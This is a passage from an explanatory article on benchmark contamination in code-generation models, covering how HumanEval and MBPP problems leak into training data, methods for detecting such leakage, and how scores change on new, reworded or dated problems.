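These are counts of files, so they don't show how many of the 164 problems had leaked. Removing near-duplicate files, a common way to clean training data, still left 291 files with HumanEval prompts.

Kocetkov and colleagues then removed the affected files and retrained a small model with 350 million parameters. Its pass@100 on HumanEval rose from 44.0% to 45.5% with one version of the data and fell from 37.0% to 36.0% with another. They suggest that small models memorize little and that the files were too few to matter. Reworded copies, which their search couldn't detect, may also have stayed in the data and kept the scores up.

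*LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which examined 83 software engineering benchmarks, reports even less leakage: three of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.8%) and four of MBPP's 974 (0.4%).

At the other extreme, Dai and colleagues classified 65.4% of MBPP's test problems as contaminated. Their method had little in common with the one that gave 3.3%:

| | MBPP's creators (2021) | Dai and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
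| Text they searched for | Lines of the reference solution | The description |
| Where they searched | Google's own training data | The web, with Bing |
| What counted as a match | More than half of the lines | Similarity above 0.7 between the words |
| Result | 3.3% | 65.4% |

MBPP's descriptions average about 16 words, and many are ordinary phrases like "find the maximum of two numbers", so an unrelated web page can easily be similar enough to count as a match. By 2024, a search could also find copies of MBPP itself. Dai and colleagues checked some matches by hand and found many of the problems on programming sites such as GeeksforGeeks. But a problem can be on the web without being in a particular model's training data, and a page with the description may not have the solution. The 65.4% is therefore the share of problems that could have been in a model's training data, not the share that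 any model was trained on.

### Searching for similar solutions

A copied program can have new variable names, so a search for identical text will miss it. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, combined two measures of similarity to catch such copies. They searched the GitHub part of the Pile, a public dataset used to train the Pythia and CodeGen-NL models, and the Python part of the Stack, used to train StarCoderBase. For each reference solution, the search had three steps:

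1. Slide a window of the solution's length through the training files, one character at a time. At each position, calculate the edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Convert it to a score from 0 to 100, and keep the 500 most similar passages.
2. Compare the solution with those 500 passages using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos turns each program into a syntax tree, a representation of how its parts fit together that leaves out the names, and measures how much of the two trees matches.
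3. Take the higher of the two scores. A score of 100 means that the training data contains a matching solution.

Each measure catches copies that the other misses. One MBPP solution checks whether all the items in some data are different, and the Stack contains a function with the same structure that checks a graph. The two use different names, so their edit-distance score is only 79, but their Dolos score is 93. Another MBPP solution appears in the Stack almost word for word, but as a comment, which Python ignores, so its Dolos score is zero even though its edit-distance score is 91.

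Riddell and colleagues then recalculated each model's accuracy without the problems that had a perfect match in its training data:

| Benchmark and training data | Problems matched | Model | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy without matched problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, the Pile | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | Pythia-12B | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| | | CodeGen-NL-16B | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| HumanEval, the Stack | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 30.5% | 22.6% |
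| MBPP, the Pile | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | Pythia-12B | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| | | CodeGen-NL-16B | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| MBPP, the Stack | 104 of 500 (20.8%) | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 41.6% | 33.8% |

The drop is especially large for Pythia on HumanEval, where 10 of the 16 problems it solved were among the 20 with a match.

This doesn't prove that the models had memorized the answers, because the matched problems may be easier. Even a weak model could write `return len(string)`, HumanEval's solution for finding the length of a string, without having seen the problem.

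To separate the two explanations, Riddell and colleagues took the 104 MBPP problems with a match in the Stack and checked how CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile instead, had done on them. If those problems were easy, CodeGen-NL should have done well, but it solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of the whole test set. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the same 104 problems. This is good evidence that seeing the solutions helped StarCoderBase, though the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The table for this comparison has only two MBPP problems with matches in both datasets, but the lists in the appendix contain at least three.

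The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also have one in the Stack. StarCoderBase solved 80% of those 20 problems, but only 64.5% of the 31 with a match in the Stack, its training data. The 20 problems may well be easy for any model.

Some of the matches are also false. Dolos can ignore numbers and arithmetic signs as well as names, so very short programs can get a perfect score even if they do different things. MBPP's solution for finding a number's last digit, `n % 10`, matched `b << 1`, which doubles a number. HumanEval's problem 36, about counting the digit 7, was matched to part of FizzBuzz, a standard exercise about multiples of 3 and 5.

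Riddell and colleagues probably missed some solutions too. They searched for only one per problem, but most problems have several, and a model may have learned from a version in Java. They therefore describe their counts as minimums, though the false matches could make some too high.

Even a genuine match in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly. One MBPP problem asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The Stack contains at least ten matches for its solution, including an identical copy with the same function name, but StarCoderBase wrote a function that adds every whole number below n. A model can learn a piece of code without connecting it to the benchmark's description.

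### Letting a model recite the benchmark

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to look for contamination in the model's output. Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model truncated HumanEval prompts. One docstring says that the function should check whether a string is "happy", and they cut it off before the definition. The model completed the docstring with the correct definition, that a string is happy if it has at least three letters and any three in a row are all different. Nobody could guess that from the word "happy", so the model had almost certainly seen the problem.

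In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues used a stricter test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, where the prompt contains no part of the problem the model might recite. They gave four base models three worked examples and a HumanEval problem, and turned off the usual stopping rules so each model kept writing after its answer until it reached the 1,024-token limit.

After answering one problem, a base model will often make up another in the same style. After answering HumanEval's problem 66, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, instead generated problems 67, 68, 69 and 70 in order, each with OpenAI's reference solution. It also reproduced a typo in problem 67's docstring, "examble" for "example". MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, produced the same problem with the same typo. The order suggests that ERNIE's training data contained the whole benchmark, not just scattered solutions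 to similar exercises.

Qin and colleagues collected four samples for each HumanEval problem and counted how many different problems the model had recited, excluding the problem in the prompt and the worked examples. A recited problem counted only if it contained the complete signature, docstring and reference solution, ignoring only capitalization and spacing, so a different working program, or the same one with a renamed variable, didn't count.

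| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced the docstring and reference solution for 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems. A model is very unlikely to do this by chance, so it is much stronger evidence of contamination than a similar solution in a dataset. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (Baidu, 2026) describes the released model as it was at the end of pre-training, so the problems must have been in the pre-training data.

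DeepSeek and Hy3 have almost certainly seen at least part of HumanEval despite their low rates, since DeepSeek's 9.1% is 15 complete problems and Hy3's 6.7% is 11. A model may also have memorized problems that it didn't recite. Qin and colleagues warn that even a rate of zero doesn't show that the training data was clean.

MBPP's rates may be too low because each model wrote only one sample per prompt and had only 256 tokens for its answer and anything that followed. That left hardly any room to reproduce a second problem with its three assertions and solution. On MBPP+, which reuses many of the same problems, the limit was 1,024 tokens, and ERNIE reproduced the descriptions of 44.7% of the problems, compared with 25.4% on MBPP.

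### Why HumanEval+ looks cleaner

ERNIE's rate falls from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, even though both have the same problems, because each dataset's own reference solution has to match. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 solutions for HumanEval+, so when ERNIE reproduces a problem with OpenAI's original solution, the problem counts as leaked for HumanEval but usually not for HumanEval+. If only the signature and docstring have to match, ERNIE's rate on HumanEval+ is 98.8%.

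HumanEval+ therefore does not protect against contamination. The low rate suggests only that the models learned the problems from the original HumanEval, not from EvalPlus's version.

A model that reproduces the original solutions may also lose points on HumanEval+. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval but 84.8% on HumanEval+, a difference of 25 problems. Liu and colleagues had found defects in 18 of OpenAI's solutions, and a model that reproduces a defective one can pass the original tests but fail those added in HumanEval+. Qin and colleagues didn't test how many of the 25 failures had this cause.

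### What the Anti-Hack score measures

To show how much a score depends on leaked problems, Qin and colleagues calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. They ran each model on the benchmark in the normal way, then marked every problem that it had recited as wrong, without changing the total number of problems. The last column below is a different calculation from the same results, which leaves the recited problems out altogether:

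| Model | HumanEval score | Anti-Hack score | Score on problems not recited (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 100.0% | 3.66% | 100% (6 problems) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 98.8% | 25.8% | 98% (43 problems) |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 88.7% | 82.6% | 89% (153 problems) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 76.4% | 67.8% | 75% (149 problems) |

ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66% because recited problems earn no credit and it recited all but six of the 164. It got those six right, so its Anti-Hack score was the highest it could have been. A model might still be able to solve a recited problem without help. One HumanEval problem, for example, is to add two numbers, which any of these models could surely do. The Anti-Hack score assumes the model could have solved none of the recited problems by itself, so it is a lower bound on the model's ability.

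Scoring ERNIE only on the six problems it didn't recite doesn't give a good estimate either, because six are far too few and it may have memorized those too. Once a model has seen nearly the whole benchmark, its results can't show how well it would have done without seeing it.

The Anti-Hack score also depends heavily on the matching rule. ERNIE's HumanEval+ score falls from 84.8% to 78.7% if the reference solution has to match, but to 1.2% if matching the signature and docstring is enough.

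The adjustment is more informative across many benchmarks. Qin and colleagues tested the four models on 20, including some for mathematics and science. ERNIE had the highest average before the adjustment, 85.2%, and the lowest after it, 68.6%. The other three averages fell by 1.3 to 5.0 points, to between 75.0% and 78.6%. Since the adjusted averages are lower bounds, they don't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. But ERNIE reproduced enough of the tests from memory that its original lead of about five points over the next model is poor evidence that it is the strongest.

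The method works best on base models, since a chat model usually stops when it has answered. Companies that sell access to their strongest models rarely release the base versions or the training data, so outsiders can't measure contamination in those models nearly as well. Contamination in an open base model can also carry over to models built from it. Baidu released ERNIE as a starting point for other developers, and a model built from it may score well on HumanEval even if the developers' own training data contains none of the problems.

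## How do scores change on new or reworded problems?

Training a model on reworded copies of HumanEval can more than double its score. Even models not trained this way tend to do worse on new problems, often by 10 points or more. But new problems are usually harder or of a different kind, so contamination is only one possible reason for the drop.

### Training on disguised copies

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much reworded copies of HumanEval problems could raise a score. A strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrote each problem with new names, a different coding style and a different implementation, but kept the behaviour the same. If a common contamination filter still recognized the copy, the model rewrote it again. Yang and colleagues also translated the problems into C, JavaScript,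 Rust, Go and Java.

They trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open coding model from Meta, on these copies and tested them on the original Python problems:

| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded copies in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Copies translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Copies translated into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

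Even training on C versions of the problems raised the Python score by about 12 points. After training on reworded Python copies, the larger model scored above the 67.0% that Yang and colleagues give for GPT-4, although Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 88.4%.

These gains are probably close to the most that reworded copies could produce, because the training data covered the whole benchmark. In ordinary training, any copies are a tiny part of the data.

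### Why filters miss them

Most filters miss reworded copies because they search for identical runs of text, which were 13 words long for GPT-3 and 50 characters long for GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues propose a two-step filter. For each test problem, the filter first finds the training items with the closest embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. GPT-4 then checks whether each of those training items is the same problem as the test problem.

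The filters were tested on 200 pairs of problems. Half the pairs consisted of a problem and its copy, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of copies that a filter finds with the share of the pairs it flags that are copies. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Filter | Exact copies | Reworded Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
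|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words in a row | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings from a general text model | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The zeros for word matching are partly built in, since the copies were rewritten until a filter of this kind missed them. But word matching also does badly on duplicates that nobody disguised on purpose. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tried seven filtering methods on the reworded duplicates it had found in Olmo 3's training data. Together, they removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. (Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, so the easiest duplicates were probably gone.)

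The language-model check also removes false alarms. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched a public training set for questions from a cybersecurity benchmark. Embeddings alone flagged 28% of the questions, but only 0.6% remained after a language model checked the matches.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DVD* that reworded copies also get past detectors that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour, such as unusually high confidence in the test text. Their tests used mathematics and science questions.

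Yang and colleagues ran their own filter on samples of three large public datasets and found matches for between 8.5% and 18.9% of HumanEval's problems. They also found matches for 12.8% of the problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. Some of these matches may be coincidental, such as one in CodeAlpaca for `sum_to_n`, which adds the numbers from 1 to n.

### Recall or practice?

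If a model has seen a hundred exercises much like the test, it isn't obvious whether its higher score is a fault in the measurement or a sign that it has learned something. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* offers some evidence on this. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model extra training on copies of half of the MBPP problems, then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

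| Extra training data | MBPP problems with copies in the data | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies mostly helped with the problems they copied, as you would expect from memorization. Reworded copies helped about equally with both halves and even more with HumanEval, which wasn't in the extra data, so their effect looks more like a general improvement in coding than memorization.

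The evidence is not strong, because each score has a standard error of three to four points. The gain on HumanEval is about 2.2 standard errors if the two scores are treated as unpaired, and the gain on the other half of MBPP is only 1.5. The paper found a different pattern on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, where reworded copies raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. They did not raise scores on a related benchmark, though Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that one.

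### Writing new problems

Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried to avoid contamination by commissioning a new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). It has 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. The problem writers, who all had experience in competitive programming, invented problems from scratch or took ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online. Every problem had to be too hard for a strong Cohere model to solve. About a third of the drafts failed a review for originality, difficulty and clarity.

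All 28 models in the comparison scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, by up to 43 percentage points (the paper writes "43%"). Here are six of them:

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% | 7 | 4 |
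| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8 | 14 |

The size of the drop is a poor measure of contamination, because LBPP is harder by design and even a model that had never seen HumanEval would probably score lower on LBPP. Many LBPP problems involve grids, graphs or techniques from programming competitions. One problem that no model solved is to write a function that counts how many times another function calls itself.

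Changes in rank are a bit more informative, since every model faces the same extra difficulty. Mistral Large scored four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, which could easily be chance by Wang's rule of thumb, but 14 points lower on LBPP, which is probably too large a gap to be chance. Mistral Large may have gained more from exposure to HumanEval, or it may be weaker on hard problems, which would hardly show on HumanEval because both models scored near its ceiling.

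Overall, though, the models' order barely changed. The ranks in the paper's table have a correlation of 0.95, and no model moved more than six places. Even if contamination affected these models' HumanEval scores, the scores still predicted well which models would do better on new problems of a similar kind.

In a cleaner experiment from the same paper, Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, the synthetic dataset with reworded HumanEval problems, to the training of Cohere's Command R. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its LBPP score didn't change. LBPP's difficulty can't have caused the HumanEval gain, because the experiment compares two versions of one model on the same problems.

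Something in the evol-instruct data seems to suit HumanEval in particular, rather than easy exercises in general. LBPP has few easy exercises, so it can't settle this, but MBPP is full of them and scores on it rose only 2%. I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

A nine-point gain on HumanEval is about 15 problems, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. A gain of a few points on LBPP could easily have gone unnoticed.

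### Sorting problems by date

A problem published after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to 612 dated problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. A fair score counts only problems newer than the model's training cutoff, or newer than its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. Comparing this score with the model's score on older problems gives an idea of how much seeing problems in training helped.

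Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems released after their training cutoffs. GPT-4o's score dropped after November 2023, its official cutoff. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters fell from about 60% on problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

The models' scores dropped at different times, close to their own cutoff or release dates, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change. If later problems had simply been harder, all the models should have dropped at the same time. Scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable for every model, so the exposure seems to have been mainly to LeetCode. A two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems and a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so small dips mean little, but DeepSeek's drop is far too large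 to be sampling error.

*ELABORATION* (2025) found a similar gap on contest problems. GPT-4o solved 50.6% of problems from before its cutoff and 38.7% of those from after it, and the average over all models fell from 32.6% to 23.3%. The average also fell within each level of difficulty (from 28.6% to 16.5% on medium problems, for example), so a larger share of hard problems can't fully explain the drop.

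Contest problems differ from docstring problems in format and requirements as well as date. The problem statement often includes a story, as in APPS, and it lists the limits on the inputs, describes the input and output formats, and works through some samples. Many problems require a complete program that reads text, prints an answer, and runs fast enough on large inputs. LiveCodeBench also has separate tasks for repairing code, predicting a program's output, and predicting the right answer to a test.

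Jain and colleagues compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems with scores on HumanEval+ and found a moderate correlation of 0.72. Most base models and commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. The smallest DeepSeek instruction model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. On HumanEval+ it beat Command R+, a model nearly 100 times its size.

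Since the base models mostly didn't have this gap, it probably came from fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to HumanEval. Fine-tuning on thousands of short exercises could cause this even if none were copied from the test. Scores on LBPP, whose problems are also new but resemble HumanEval's, agreed much more closely with HumanEval scores. The two comparisons used different models, but this suggests that some of the disagreement between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench comes from the kind of task rather than from contamination.

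### Same task, new story

Rewording a problem keeps its difficulty closer to the original. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) automated this for HumanEval and MBPP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invents a setting such as banking or health care, gives each input a meaning in that setting, and rewrites the description to match. The reference solution and tests stay the same. The model then checks the new description against the original and the reference solution, and starts again if either check fails.

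One HumanEval problem asks for a function that splits a string into words at commas and spaces. In the new version, the reader is building a recommendation system and has to break a user's post into keywords.

The table below gives the chance of solving a problem within three attempts. On the reworded problems, each attempt uses a different rewording.

| Model | Original problems | Reworded problems |
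|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the test problems | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the test problems | 88% | 24% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 48% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 64% |

Comparing scores on the original and reworded problems reveals when a model has memorized the test. Training a small Llama model on the test problems raised its score by 60 points on the originals but lowered it by four points on the reworded versions.

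Ordinary models lost between 4 and 11 points. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new descriptions are also longer, and Chen, Pusarla and Ray admit that some contain enough extra information that they could confuse a reader. In a manual check, about 5% of the reworded problems didn't match the originals. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the only model that, on both benchmarks, scored suspiciously high on the originals relative to its score on the reworded problems.

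Testing on reworded problems can also miss contamination. The CodeLlama models trained on disguised copies of HumanEval problems did very well on the original HumanEval, even though that training didn't include its wording. A model that has learned the solutions this way might do just as well on another rewording.

### Similar wording, new task

A harder test to pass by memory is one that looks familiar but has a different answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution from MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, such as a constraint or the direction of a condition. GPT-5 then edited the description as little as possible to fit. As a control, it also reworded the original descriptions without changing the task:

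| Change | Relative drop on MBPP+ | Relative drop on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | 0% | 5.4% |
| Similar wording, new task | 11.8% | 45.9% |

These are averages over models, and the larger models' scores on MBPP+ hardly dropped. Llama 3.1 70B's score did not fall when the task changed, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 3%. So these two models can't have been getting most of their MBPP+ score by reproducing memorized answers.

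The large drop on BigCodeBench is harder to interpret. Four programmers judged 79% of the changed tasks to be about as hard as the originals and split the rest almost evenly between harder and easier, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause. But Zhang and colleagues stress that failing a changed task doesn't prove the original was in the training data. A model may just be bad at adapting a familiar solution.

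Much newer models also lose points when longer tasks change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks for AI agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) altered the programs in benchmarks on understanding code without changing what the programs do, and all ten models it tested scored significantly lower.

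### When vaguer descriptions help

Not every change to a description lowers the score. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, made 3,651 altered prompts from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. These are the average changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Alteration | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
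|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

A HumanEval docstring usually states each requirement once. In problem 5, the function must insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list, and without that phrase only the example shows where the number goes. A contest problem often repeats a requirement in its description, limits and samples, so losing one sentence matters less.

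Average scores on LiveCodeBench change little because gains and losses on individual problems nearly cancel out. With vaguer wording, a typical model solved about 41 problems it had previously failed and failed 43 it had previously solved. In one problem, people exchange the currency of each country for that of the next. One model worked backwards through the countries and got the wrong answer, but when "currency" was changed to "resource", it worked forwards and got the right one. Akli and colleagues suggest that some words lead a model to use a memorized solution that doesn't fit the problem.

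Akli and colleagues found 47 cases in which an altered LiveCodeBench prompt helped at least two models and hurt none, and they take this as a sign that the original wording was misleading. But with 1,055 problems and ten models, there would have been roughly 65 such cases if the same number of improvements and failures had fallen on problems at random. The count is therefore no evidence that many prompts are misleading, though individual ones may well be. Akli and colleagues themselves call the study exploratory and say that the improvements could be coincidental.

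### What each remedy costs

Only the developer can filter the training data, and a thorough search takes a lot of computing. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, computing embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 processors, and that covered just 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data along with its later training data. Filtering could also remove too much. Every MBPP problem had at least one equivalent in the data searched, and deleting all such exercises would remove ordinary practice material along with the leaks.

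Secret tests avoid this problem as long as they stay secret, but outsiders can't inspect the problems or the failures, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer also receives the prompts. Matton and colleagues published LBPP for openness, knowing they could not then stop it from leaking. New problems are also expensive to replace. By their estimate, a single good example can cost dozens of dollars, so the drafts for a benchmark of LBPP's size would cost at least several thousand.

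Dated problems take little work to collect, because contest sites already write and check them. But fewer of them can be used to test each new model, because its training cutoff is later. LiveCodeBench gained about 38 problems a month, so three months after its cutoff a model could be tested on only about 115, fewer than in HumanEval. The method also depends on developers reporting cutoff dates honestly, and a new problem can still resemble an old one. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) argues that testing on problems from after the cutoff may not be enough to show that a model can generalize, although it found that recent reasoning models generalized surprisingly well.

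Generated variants are the easiest to replace with new ones. DyCodeEval can combine 50 settings with 50 sets of meanings for the inputs, which gives 2,500 possible versions of each problem, and average scores varied little across ten generated sets. The main difficulty is checking the variants. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, the share of new problems that matched the originals fell from 95% to 83%. Even at 95%, about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems would be wrong, which is enough to hide the difference between two strong models.

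## What does a high score say about coding ability now?

A chat model with a high score on HumanEval or MBPP can write short Python functions from clear descriptions. Nearly every current chat model can do this, so the score hardly distinguishes the strong ones from each other. Scores still vary widely among base models, and developers still report HumanEval for them.

### Current scores

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, describe 801-30B-A3B, a model from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI. They compared it with other open base models of roughly similar size, then gave six of the models the same light fine-tuning and tested them again. These are the average first-attempt scores:

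| Model | HumanEval, base model | HumanEval, after fine-tuning | MBPP, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 78.8% | 95.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.0% | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71.8% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 70.0% | 94.1% | 89.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 64.8% | 93.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.1% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

The fine-tuning used 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% as many as 801-30B-A3B's pre-training. That is probably too little to teach a model much new programming, so much of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. The fine-tuned models also had far more room to reason, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer compared with 2,048 for the base models.

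The Chinese company DeepSeek reports similar HumanEval scores for its base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 62.8% for V3.2, 69.5% for V4-Flash and 76.8% for V4-Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 79.4% for the newest model.

Next to these, the 100% that Qin and colleagues measured for ERNIE's base model and the 98.8% for MiMo's look suspicious. Those were also the two models that recited most of HumanEval. Qin and colleagues' test setup may explain part of the difference, since they measured 76.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seven points above DeepSeek's own figure. Even so, a near-perfect score from a base model is a good reason to check for contamination.

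Developers now emphasize other tests for finished models. According to Kadam, the model releases of 2026 are dominated by benchmarks in which a model works as an agent or changes a whole software project. DeepSeek, for example, used two of these, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, to track the later training of V4.1-Flash.

Most of the recent scores on the stricter versions come from independent researchers. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five older OpenAI models on HumanEval+, and their best scores ranged from 85% to 92%. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 34% to 78% on HumanEval+ and 46% to 71% on MBPP+.

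### What the scores are still good for

These benchmarks can still distinguish between small models. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ only for models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and LiveCodeBench for larger ones.

These benchmarks can also reveal that something has broken. *Compound Prompt Constraints* tried 27 prompts on each model, with different instructions about format, persona and urgency. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ with the plain prompt and 91.5% with the best one, a difference of 52 problems. Rewording a prompt can't improve a model's programming ability that much, so something about the plain prompt probably kept the harness from getting usable code. Competent models usually score around 90% on this benchmark, so a score of 60% is a clear sign that something may be wrong.

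Developers also use HumanEval to track a model's progress during training. Cai and colleagues tested their model on it throughout pre-training with several prompting methods, and took the highest score at each point because the best method changed as training went on. This makes a formatting problem less likely to be mistaken for a lack of ability, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

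Training can keep improving a model even when its benchmark score stays flat. Over one long stretch of training, one model's average across its base-model benchmarks stayed at about 64 to 66. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions saved during that stretch, and the average score on a second set of benchmarks rose from 70.5 to 72.9 across these versions. They fine-tuned each version only once, so small differences between neighbouring versions may be noise.

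The problems themselves are useful for building other tests. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) starts from HumanEval and MBPP problems, asks models to revise their code over several rounds of conversation, and uses EvalPlus's tests to check that the code still works.

### Why they can't rank strong models

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 led 801-30B-A3B on HumanEval by 0.2 percentage points, or less than half a problem. Prompt wording alone can change a score by much more. Of five OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 had the HumanEval+ score that varied least with the prompt, and it still ranged from 84.8% to 90.9%. o3-mini ranked last of the five with the plain prompt but first, by one problem, when each model used its own best prompt.

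Base models' scores are further apart, but their order can change from one coding benchmark to the next. 801-30B-A3B came first of seven on HumanEval and fifth on MultiPL-E, which Cai and colleagues ran in ten languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest HumanEval score of DeepSeek's four base models but the highest score on BigCodeBench, which tests library calls, at 63.9% against 56.8% to 60.6% for the others. Developers who looked only at HumanEval would conclude that each new DeepSeek model was better at coding than V3.2.

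### Problems that every model failed

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (November 2025), Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues examined problems that models still fail. They gave six models one attempt at each of 865 problems from four benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of HumanEval's 164 problems and 11 of the 378 from MBPP. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed 32 of each.

All six models failed 114 of the problems. Sharifloo and colleagues read the failed programs and sorted the mistakes into four kinds. One problem can count under several, because the models often failed in different ways:

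| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 164 | 378 | 175 | 148 |
| Failed by all six models | 1 | 2 | 35 | 76 |
| Mistook it for another kind of problem | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Flawed or incomplete method | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Missed an unusual case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

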